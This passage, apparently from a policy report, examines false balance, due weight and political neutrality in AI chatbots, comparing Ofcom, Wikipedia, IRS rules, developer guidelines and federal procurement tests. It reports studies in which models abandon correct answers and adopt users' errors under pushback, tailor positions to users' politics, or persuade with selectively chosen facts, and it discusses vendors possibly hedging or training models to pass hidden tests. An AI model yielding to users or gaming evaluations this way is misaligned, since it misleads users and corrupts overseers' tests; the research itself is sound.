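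Repeated disagreement has a stronger effect, even on leading models. UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) describes tests of up to 33 leading models in 13 languages. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly but often abandoned correct answers when users disagreed. In one experiment, researchers kept challenging 15 models that had started with the right answers. *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the university's account, reports that every model eventually adopted some of the user's errors, though not every model changed every answer.

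These findings are compatible with Cheon's if one expression of doubt has little effect on a model but persistent disagreement eventually changes its answers. Neither study tested a neutrality requirement, and adopting a user's error goes further than false balance. One guess is that training a model not to dismiss users' political views might make it adopt their errors sooner.

Information about a user can affect a model's answers even if the user doesn't argue. During the COP30 climate conference, the campaign group Global Witness compared how chatbots answered test users with conventional beliefs and test users with conspiratorial ones. According to its account in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots' behaviour ranged from continuing to give scientific information to encouraging the test users to follow climate deniers.

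Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, looked for such differences on a larger scale. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated every request for 100 invented Americans of different ages, occupations and backgrounds. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.86, and the models ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, with Grok-4 the most consistent. The researchers cite the executive order and suggest that consistency could indicate less ideological partiality. But they didn't check whether the facts were true, and some variation is harmless, since a coal miner and a student might get different but accurate facts about energy.

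Models adapt to the user on questions of policy. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious topics using pairs of prompts with different politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards the user's side. These answers were positions on policy, so they don't show that models change the facts to suit the user.

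### Training for truth and political lean

An older experiment took the opposite approach, training models for truth and then measuring their political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three model sizes and four different sets of facts. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

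The researchers had removed the few political items from the training facts, so those items can't explain the lean. They also checked whether simple patterns of wording could explain it and found this likely for only one of the four sets. They left the cause open. GPT-3.5 wrote the paired statements, and the researchers checked them for relevance and quality but not for truth. The left-leaning statements may have been true more often on subjects such as climate, or the models may have picked up political associations in pre-training, before the training on facts.

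Later work gives some support to the pre-training explanation. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political behaviour correlates closely with the political content of their training data, but left the relation between political stance and factual accuracy to future research. We therefore still don't know whether moving a truthful model towards the political centre would make it less truthful. The reward models were also small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion weights.

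Treating political sides evenly might improve accuracy in some cases. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) reports that ChatGPT rejected a disproportionate share of statements related to the AfD, a far-right German party, even when it lacked the knowledge to judge them. Researchers can swap the party's name in a statement to check whether a model rejects claims because of the party involved. If it does, correcting this would probably make the model more accurate as well as more neutral.

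### What false balance does to readers

The evidence about readers is firmer, and much of it is older than today's chatbots. Derek Koehler, the psychologist who warned that exact figures may not be enough, published the clearest experiments in 2016, in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*. All participants saw exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and they distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. On the high-consensus issues, they were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Missing information can't explain the difference, because both groups saw the count.

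In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how two-sided news coverage affects beliefs about vaccines and autism. They assigned 327 people to read a news article that argued for a link between the two, argued against one, gave both sides, or covered something unrelated. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. That belief seemed to explain why they were less certain.

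John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker reported in *Neutralizing Misinformation Through Inoculation* (2017) that news coverage giving climate contrarians an equal voice lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, especially among supporters of free markets. Explaining the consensus or the misleading technique beforehand offset the harm. This result is more hopeful than Koehler's, though a model able to attach such a warning could also leave out the false balance.

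These experiments used news articles and expert comments. Nobody seems to have repeated them with falsely balanced chatbot answers, but there is little reason to expect readers to do better with a chatbot. A related experiment shows that a model can mislead people with true statements if it selects them to support one side. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model that argued for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. People still came to believe the theories somewhat more, although the model was much more effective when it argued against them. In some conversations, the model drifted into arguing against the theory while setting out the facts, and belief fell by about 14 points. The half of a falsely balanced answer that defends the weaker side may also consist of true statements selected to support that side.

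Users' own politics may not protect them from a chatbot's slant either. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two experiments in which people discussed political headlines with chatbots that researchers had given an ideological slant. The conversations changed people's trust in both true and false headlines, whether or not the chatbot shared their politics.

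## Giving each view weight in proportion to the evidence

Due weight is the rule that a view should receive space and credence in proportion to the evidence or expert support for it. A model that followed it would answer that the measles vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause autism. It might add that some parents believe otherwise and explain why the studies count against that belief. The rule is neutral in procedure, but its results may favor one party. British broadcasters, Wikipedia's editors, American tax officials and AI developers have tried versions of it, with mixed results.

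Weighting a view by the evidence for it is different from weighting it by the number of experts who hold it. Suppose 100 experts each consider a claim 70% probable. If a journalist asks whether they think it is true, all 100 will say yes. But if 70% is the right probability, a model that treated the claim as certain would add 0.09 to its expected Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. Similarly, three dissenters in 100 don't make a claim 3% likely to be false, since the three may have very good evidence or none.

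Space is an even worse measure. In a 300-word answer, a view with 3% support would get nine words, too few to explain why it is wrong to a user who believes it. It makes more sense for a model to match its stated confidence to the evidence and let the length depend on what the user needs to know. Broadcasters and encyclopedia editors rarely state probabilities, so their rules deal mostly with space and prominence.

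### British broadcasting

The Communications Act 2003 requires British broadcasters to present news with "due impartiality", and the regulator Ofcom enforces this duty. *Section five* of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters needn't give every view equal time or include every argument. On major political controversies, they must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight. Ofcom does not tie that weight to evidence alone, since what is due also depends on the type of programme and what its audience expects.

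Broadcasters have more freedom on a question that is "broadly settled". Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) gives the science of human-caused warming as an example, and advises that impartiality doesn't always require broadcasters to include a view that contradicts established fact. Broadcasters may consider whether scientists have established the point and whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions appear to challenge it when deciding if an issue is settled. Including political parties is a weakness, because a party could help to reopen a scientific question just by disputing it. Under this guidance, the human cause of warming might not count as settled in the United States.

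Settled questions can also fall outside the due weight rule. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that denied that people were the main cause of warming. Ofcom received 265 complaints from the public and a 176-page complaint from a group that included scientists. Ofcom (2008) replied that it "is not a fact-finding tribunal" and examined only four of the many kinds of inaccuracy alleged. According to The Independent, Ofcom accepted that the film contained errors but found that it had not misled viewers so badly as to cause harm or offence. It also decided that the impartiality rules did not apply to the first four of the film's five parts, because they did not deal with a political controversy or current policy. Because the finding was settled, the film could dispute it for most of its length without giving the other side due weight. The code's accuracy rule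 did not apply either, because the film wasn't news. A due weight rule needs a separate duty of accuracy that covers settled questions, and the truth-seeking principle provides one for federal buyers.

The BBC had the opposite problem of giving weak views too much weight. Its governing body at the time, the BBC Trust, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to review its science coverage. According to Chemistry World, Jones reported in 2011 that the coverage was generally good, but that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality guidelines in an "over-rigid" way and gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". He called the climate coverage a "microcosm of false balance", according to Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012). He recommended due weight, which meant telling audiences where scientific opinion lay while still covering real scientific disagreements.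 Mark Walport, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, agreed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to BBC Trust review of science* that "impartiality at any cost" could make science coverage highly misleading.

The remedy affects which guests a programme invites. For a discussion of research on primates, the science editor of the BBC's *Newsnight* suggested two scientists with different perspectives instead of one guest for and one against, which the Trust cited as progress. But Carbon Brief found several climate discussions from 2012 that kept the old format. *Newsnight* followed a careful report on Arctic sea ice with a debate between a sceptical Conservative politician and the leader of the Green Party. The producers had apparently booked them to discuss policy, but they argued about the science instead. These were a few examples from a large output, so they don't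 show how common the problem was. Jones thought that little had changed. Ponsford (2014), in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*, reports his complaint that BBC News had failed to act on his findings.

The same thing happened in August 2017, when a presenter on Radio 4's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer and prominent climate sceptic, about a new film by Al Gore. The BBC had invited Lawson to discuss the economics of renewable energy, but he also told listeners that all the experts agreed extreme weather had not increased, and that official figures showed a slight fall in average world temperature over the past ten years. Both statements were false. After the claim about temperature, the presenter said there was "an argument on both sides" and returned to solar power.

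Ofcom (2018) treated the economic and scientific claims separately. It accepted as "duly accurate" Lawson's statements that England had some of the world's highest energy costs and that Britain taxed fossil fuels and subsidised renewable energy. The BBC and one of the complainants drew different conclusions from the same government source, and the BBC's environment analyst judged that Gore was right about the world and Lawson about Britain. Ofcom found that the two scientific claims broke the rule on accurate news because nobody had adequately challenged them during the programme. It also criticised the introduction for not telling listeners that Lawson's view ran against the weight of scientific opinion. Ofcom was most concerned that the BBC had made a similar mistake with the same guest in 2014.

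The ruling is a sensible application of due weight. Someone with a minority view may speak, provided that the audience knows it is a minority view and somebody corrects false statements of fact. But enforcement was slow, with the ruling coming eight months after the interview. *Today* examined Lawson's claims the morning after the interview, but at 6:50, when many who had heard him just after 8:30 were probably not listening. The BBC's complaints unit at first called the two false claims "at the least, contestable" and didn't call them wrong until January 2018.

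In Britain, broadcasters first judge how much weight to give each view, Ofcom can review that judgment after a complaint, and the courts can review Ofcom's decision. On 4 December 2026 the High Court upheld a £100,000 fine on the channel GB News over a programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took questions from an audience. The channel is considering an appeal, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). Others think Ofcom is too lenient. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, argues that the regulator has no legal basis for treating current affairs programmes more loosely than news. Complaints about bias can't show who is right. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, cite a 2018 survey in which 50% of right-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 41% of left-wing respondents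 thought it leaned right.

One court decision bears on whether a market of differently slanted chatbots could be neutral as a whole. The Russian channel RT argued that it didn't have to include the British government's view in certain programmes because the rest of the media already presented it. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the court rejected this argument because the Act places the duty on each provider. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse a slanted model by pointing to a rival with the opposite slant.

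### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has no outside regulator, and its volunteer editors apply due weight through a policy called "neutral point of view". The policy requires an article to include all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among the public or among editors does not count. In 2003, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested as a rule of thumb that an editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. He said a view held by a tiny minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in an article about that view.

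Prominence in reliable sources is only a proxy for evidence. Wikipedia bans original research, so its editors can't weigh the studies themselves and must rely on scholars and journalists to do it. Editors will therefore usually repeat experts' mistakes and correct them only after the experts do.

Wikipedia editors settle disputes about weight on each article's public discussion page. If they can't agree, they can ask uninvolved editors to comment. They are supposed to decide by the quality of the arguments, not by counting votes. An elected committee can ban people who behave badly, but it doesn't rule on what an article should contain. Editors also keep a public list that rates the reliability of hundreds of sources. They judged the *Daily Mail* generally unreliable in 2017, and later gave Fox News the same rating for its political coverage.

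This process works only if enough independent editors take part. For about a decade, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia. They blocked their opponents, so the neutrality policy did little to stop them from slanting articles towards a nationalist account of history, including articles on the crimes of Croatia's fascist wartime regime. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published a report on the takeover in 2021.

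Critics of the English-language site object more to its sources. Elon Musk complained that Wikipedia treats "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source and so becomes an extension of it. In October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia written by the language model Grok.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. Their instructions gave an eight-part definition of neutrality, based on Wikipedia's policy, that included presenting significant views proportionally and not exaggerating fringe ones. On average across the four models, 39% of the Grokipedia ratings and 29.7% of the Wikipedia ratings indicated bias.

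| Grader model | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 84.2% |

All four graders favoured Wikipedia, including Grok, which shares its name with Grokipedia. But without Claude's ratings, the average gap falls from about nine percentage points to six. The graders also had very different standards, and all four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles.

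Politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings for Grokipedia, but only 6% for Wikipedia. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to those whose parties supported gay rights and immigration.

Wikipedia may have had an advantage because the graders used its own definition of neutrality. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the result. The models may still favor Wikipedia because developers commonly train language models on it, and they may have learned to rate its style as neutral. The researchers also haven't compared the models' ratings with people's.

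The audit is better evidence about tone than about due weight. A grader that reads a single article can detect loaded language, but it can't easily judge whether a scandal got too many paragraphs, because that depends on how reliable sources covered the politician's whole career. An article about a politician who stole public money should also be more negative than one about a politician who didn't.

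### Two American tax cases

Broadcasters and encyclopedia editors can rely on experience and argument to decide how much weight each view deserves. An American official who applies such a standard to speech must also satisfy the Constitution, which the tax authorities found difficult to do.

Educational organisations can be exempt from federal income tax. Under a Treasury regulation, an organisation that advocated a viewpoint could still count as educational if it gave a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to reach their own conclusions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused the exemption to Big Mama Rag, a feminist newspaper in Denver. The reasons officials first gave included its publication of articles "promoting lesbianism".

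In *Big Mama Rag v. United States* (1980), a federal appeals court struck down the "full and fair exposition" test for tax exemption as unconstitutionally vague. The regulation didn't make clear which organisations had to pass the test as advocates, and in practice officials applied it to groups they considered controversial. It also didn't explain what made an account full or fair. The government argued that officials could separate facts from opinions, or appeals to the mind from appeals to the emotions, but the court thought these distinctions were too uncertain to guide them. An official could therefore judge a newspaper by their personal opinion of its views. "Neutral" and "ideological" in the executive order leave similar room for personal opinion, although the government may have more freedom when it chooses products for its own use than when it decides who gets a tax exemption.

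The IRS then proposed a test of method. It came before the same court in *National Alliance v. United States* (1983), which concerned a white supremacist organisation that published a racist and antisemitic newsletter. The judges thought the new test reduced the vagueness but did not decide whether it reduced it enough. They didn't need to, because they found that the newsletter was not educational on any reasonable reading of the word. The IRS published its criteria in 1986 as Revenue Procedure 86-43. An official applies them as follows:

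1. Set aside whether the viewpoint is correct or popular. An organisation may advocate an unpopular view and still be educational.
2. Ask whether the organisation gives a factual foundation for its view, and develops its argument from the facts in a way that would help a reader learn.
3. Look for four signs that the method is not educational:
   - viewpoints unsupported by facts make up a significant portion of its communications;
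   - it distorts the facts that it offers as support;
   - it makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging terms, and bases its conclusions more on strong feelings than on objective evaluation;
   - it doesn't try to develop the audience's understanding, because it ignores their background or training in the subject.
4. Consider all the circumstances. In exceptional cases an organisation may qualify even if one or more of these signs are present.

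An organisation that disagrees with the decision can go to court. In 1994 the United States Tax Court rejected a claim that the criteria were themselves too vague.

The criteria suit factual questions fairly well. An article that cited the large Danish studies and concluded that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism would pass even if it didn't present the opposite view. An article that relied on the retracted study of 12 children without mentioning the retraction or the later research could fail for distorting the facts. The official would have to know something about the evidence to see this, so officials still have to judge facts even if they ignore whether a conclusion is correct.

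But the test sets a minimum standard and doesn't measure how much weight each view gets. A writer who calmly presents only the true facts that help one side might pass. The chatbot that used accurate information to argue for conspiracy theories could have done quite well on all four points. A federal tester could use similar criteria to detect unsupported claims, but would need something else to detect a misleading selection of supported ones.

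### What AI developers have written

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted something close to due weight in their published guidelines for how their models should behave. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. The model should also explain how much support each view has and give it attention accordingly. This is close to Wikipedia's policy, but OpenAI provided no list of reliable sources and no public process for making one.

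In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should be reticent mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally give the answer plainly, even if some people will dislike it. Claude would therefore give a balanced answer about the ethics of abortion and a direct one about whether vaccines cause autism. The word "consensus" still needs interpreting, since the relevant scientists agree about vaccines but the public does not. The emphasis on clear evidence favours reading it as consensus among the relevant scientists.

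Neither document gives anyone outside the developer a way to settle a dispute about how much weight a view deserves. The developer's staff, raters and grader models determine which answers are rewarded in training, and the model then estimates the weight itself each time it answers. A user can report an answer, but the developer decides whether to change anything, and it can also change the policy. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times, most recently in October 2026, so an agency that relies on a particular passage should name the edition in its contract.

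A developer with a good policy on due weight may also give its model other instructions that produce false balance. For example, if a user asked for an essay arguing that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism, Claude might follow Anthropic's even-handedness prompt and end with the case that it does, which Claude's constitution wouldn't require.

### The dispute over sources

Critics of due weight argue that it only moves the political dispute from the answers to the sources. Musk could reject Wikipedia without rejecting proportionality, by objecting to what its editors counted as reliable. Anyone who controls the list of sources can largely determine the answer, even if the editors or the model apply the list impartially.

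This problem is serious when the evidence is close, but it shrinks as the evidence becomes more lopsided. Suppose 12 independent and equally good sources support one answer and 8 support another. Someone who wanted the two sides to look evenly matched would have to exclude only 4 sources. If the split were 90 to 10, they would have to exclude 80, and would need a reason that applied to those 80 but not to the 10 they kept on the same side. They couldn't justify the exclusions by saying those sources gave the wrong answer, because the sources are supposed to help decide which answer is right.

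A tester can therefore choose the standards for sources before looking at the political question. She might ask whether a source publishes its data, corrects its errors and has been right on questions that political parties don't dispute. Someone who trusts medical journals about antibiotics but not about vaccines should be able to explain what the journals do differently when they publish vaccine research.

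She can then remove the sources that one side distrusts and check whether the answer changes. On vaccines and autism, she could drop every American health agency and drug company and still have the Danish studies. On the 2020 election in Arizona, she could rely on the review that Republican state senators commissioned. On climate change, she could use the work of Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted earlier temperature records. His team, which received some of its money from a foundation run by the conservative businessman Charles Koch, concluded in 2012 that people had caused almost all the recent warming. On the minimum wage, the answer would depend on which studies she kept, and an honest model should tell the user so.

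This check has limits. Ninety news reports based on one government announcement amount to a single source, and researchers who share an assumption can all make the same mistake. The sources that replace distrusted ones can also be worse. Vlahos and colleagues cite studies that found an earlier version of Grokipedia had lower-quality citations than Wikipedia, with more use of unreliable sources in political and controversial articles. No list will satisfy someone who rejects every source that gives an unwelcome answer. If that person is an official who decides whether a vendor has met its contract, the vendor may have to change the answer or lose the sale.

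## Who decides what the evidence shows

A tester who checks a chatbot for truthfulness needs an answer key. Who writes the key hardly matters on most factual questions, because any competent person would give much the same answers, but it matters a great deal on politically contested questions. Under GSA's contract clause, the government writes the key as the customer, and its leaders have taken sides on some of these questions.

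### The power to test, suspend and terminate

GSA's March 2026 draft and its October clause both let the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The March draft also required the contractor to supply the tools for running these tests on the same system that federal staff use. The terms for enforcing the results changed from one version to the next:

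| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the tests | No duty to disclose | Only when the government acts against the contractor over bias | Not mentioned in Will's account |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | "At any time" |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contractor pays if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, up to a percentage left blank | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

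Under the March draft, the government could keep even the results to itself. The law firm Baker Botts objected that a vendor would have no way to challenge the method or see its scores before the government acted. The June draft partly addressed this objection. Pullin and colleagues read it as requiring the government to reveal its benchmarks whenever it cited bias as the reason for an adverse action. ACT, a trade group that represents small technology companies, read the exception more narrowly in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), as covering only termination. On that reading, the government could suspend a model without showing the vendor which answers had failed.

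Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the chance to fix a problem after written notice as one of the June draft's improvements, but the draft set no minimum time for the fix. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) suggested 30 or 60 days. It also complained that bidders couldn't price the risk while the cap on costs was left blank for each contracting officer to fill in.

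In October GSA fixed the cap at 25%, but it also removed the condition on suspension, as Will reports. The second change matters less than it seems, because no agency has to use a chatbot it has bought, and federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience. The removal costs may also be small. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and 25% of an order at that price is 25 cents. A vendor has more to fear from the termination, because other agencies normally check whether a bidder has lost a contract for cause.

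Baker Botts sees a larger risk in the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly bill the government for something they haven't delivered. The company owes triple damages plus a penalty for every false invoice, and an employee who knows of the breach can sue on the government's behalf. Employees and other private parties filed 1,297 such cases in the 2025 fiscal year. In his memorandum, Russell Vought tells agencies to mark the requirements as material to payment, which is one of the things a claimant has to prove. But Baker Botts notes that the Supreme Court doesn't accept a label as proof of materiality, and that liability depends on what the company actually believed. A developer who sincerely thinks its model's answers are accurate should have a good defence, though a reseller who certifies facts about a model it can't inspect is in a weaker position.

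### Reactions from vendors, lawyers and supporters

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) found that many concerned who should answer for a model's behaviour. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for those models and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition argued that a model's neutrality depends mostly on its training data and weights, which a company that only installs the model can't change. It wanted contractors to be liable only for problems caused by their own conduct.

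The Coalition also called the words "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable, and asked GSA to replace them with objective criteria or an established test. ACT feared that the hidden benchmarks could change with a new administration or agency head, or because an official disliked how a company had negotiated. It asked for a high-level description of the tests at signing, which the government could not change later. It is reasonable to fix the test method this way, but the expected answers have to be able to change when the evidence does.

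Baker Botts warned that some state laws push companies to test their systems for discrimination by race or sex, and that a federal official could treat this testing as ideological under the March draft. The firm also pointed out that developers often make a model refuse questions it can't answer reliably. The draft's ban on refusals under a company's own policies could therefore have made answers less truthful.

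GSA's October revision partly satisfied many critics. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the neutrality requirement is "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, saw less room for political abuse but thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she wanted the government to test for bias. But she worried that "ideological content" means different things to different people, and that officials could use the phrase to exclude whatever they disliked.

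Supporters think critics exaggerate the burden. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told the Associated Press in July 2025 that the executive order doesn't dictate any output and mostly calls for companies to disclose how they deliberately steer their models. That was a fair account of the order's disclosure option, though GSA's June draft was much stricter. Supporters also have a good argument for testing, since a vendor's documents may not reveal a slant, and taxpayers of either party have an interest in the government not buying a product that slants its answers. ACT itself accepts one reason for keeping the questions secret, which is that a company that knows them can train its model just to pass the test.

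### Whether hidden tests make vendors hedge

A developer who can't see the test has to guess how the government will mark a direct answer to a contested factual question. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the government would penalise a direct answer and a 1% chance that it would penalise a hedged one. If the test includes 20 such questions and the risks are independent, a model that answers directly has a 64% chance of at least one penalty, and a model that hedges has an 18% chance. The risks probably aren't independent, because the same officials choose all the answers. But even if they are perfectly correlated, hedging is safer, with a 1% chance of a penalty rather than 5%.

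These numbers are invented, but developers have some reason to think that hedging is the smaller risk, since the best-known tests of neutrality rarely penalise false balance. Hedging also lets the developer avoid trouble with the contract, while the agency's staff get the less accurate answers.

Vendors also have reasons not to hedge. The government may test for truthfulness too, and other customers dislike evasive chatbots. Hedging also doesn't always protect a vendor from political complaints. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded explanations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

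As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published evidence that the federal tests have made any model hedge more. ACT warned mainly of higher prices and fewer small bidders, and the Coalition warned of a chilling effect on contractors' use of AI. Developers were already pursuing political balance before the order. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the models to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. So if a model hedges more than its 2024 predecessor, its developer may have been responding to customers or critics, or acting on its own views. A researcher could get better evidence by asking the federal and public versions of the same model the same factual questions, though this would miss any change the developer had made to the weights both versions share.

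### When the government takes a position on a fact

Vendors have to guess partly because the government's own statements don't always follow the evidence. Scientific American reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) web page on vaccines and autism had cited decades of research showing no link. In November 2025, the agency declared that this conclusion was not evidence-based. *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy* (Rudy, 2025) quotes another sentence accusing health authorities of having "ignored" studies that supported a link. The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk and a note attributing this to an agreement with the senator who chaired the health committee.

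The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, said he had personally instructed the CDC to make the change, according to Pharmacy Times' *CDC’s Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*. His department's spokesman repeated the new wording to reporters. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) also quotes Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics. She replied that since 1998 independent researchers in seven countries had carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people, and that these showed no link between vaccines and autism.

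A federal tester could take the answer key from the CDC's page or from the studies, and the same model would pass one test and fail the other. Under the truth-seeking principle, the studies are the better source, because official statements have no special status. If a user asks what the CDC's website says, the model should report the agency's position accurately and attribute it to the agency. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model should give the evidence and may add that the agency has disputed it.

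It would be a mistake to ignore official sources altogether. Most of what anyone knows about American unemployment or measles cases comes from federal agencies. How far a model should revise its view when an agency changes position depends on whether the agency would have made the same change if the facts had been different:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{link} \mid \text{change})}{\Pr(\text{no link} \mid \text{change})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{link})}{\Pr(\text{no link})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{change} \mid \text{link})}{\Pr(\text{change} \mid \text{no link})}$$

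Kennedy had argued for a link between vaccines and autism for about twenty years before he took office, so he would probably have ordered the change whether or not the link was real. Suppose he was 90% likely to order it if vaccines cause autism and 80% likely if they don't. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.125, so a model that had given the link a probability of 1 in 1,000 should raise it to only about 1.1 in 1,000. A large new study by the agency's scientists would deserve much more weight because it could have come out either way.

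The origin of COVID-19 is a harder case, because an honest model should hedge. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence. An advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, though it could not exclude a laboratory accident without information that China had withheld. In April 2025 the White House had replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page that presented a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. A model that acknowledged the uncertainty, as the truth-seeking principle requires, would contradict the White House.

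Other official statements concern questions with clearer answers. In January 2026, on the anniversary of the attack on the Capitol, the White House published a page describing the 2020 election as riddled with fraud, although hand counts and reviews had confirmed the result. Federal advice on climate change conflicts. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five authors who think mainstream assessments exaggerate the harm from warming. Two months later the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". A contracting officer who wanted an official source for the answer key could use either one.

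### Testing Chinese models for political narratives

The government has already tested models for political falsehoods, but only a foreign government's. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first such evaluation that September, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on security, ability and political content. It found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models.

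CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its answers were heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. This comparison is useful because it needs no answer key. If a model gives different accounts of the same event in two languages, at least one must be wrong or incomplete.

Counting inaccurate narratives is better than counting agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. A model that correctly reports China's high-speed rail mileage agrees with the party but loses no marks, because the claim is true. But a test that covers only one government's falsehoods can't establish that a model is neutral. A model that repeated false claims by American officials, or that rejected true claims because the Chinese government made them, could get an excellent score. The subject was also easy for a federal office to judge, because American officials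 and independent historians largely agree about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. CAISI could therefore mark the answers without contradicting its own government.

It's hard to know how CAISI would handle the vaccine question. The Action Plan that commissioned the Chinese evaluations also directed CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Technical staff might still write an accurate test for domestic claims, but they would be working for superiors who had already ordered changes to the agency's guidance.

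China's own rule more openly combines accuracy requirements with political ones. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. Companies must also take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required output to be true and accurate, but regulators softened that absolute duty into a duty of effort, much as GSA did three years later.

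A technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 turns the rule into a test. A company assesses its model as follows:

1. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including violations of core socialist values, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable.
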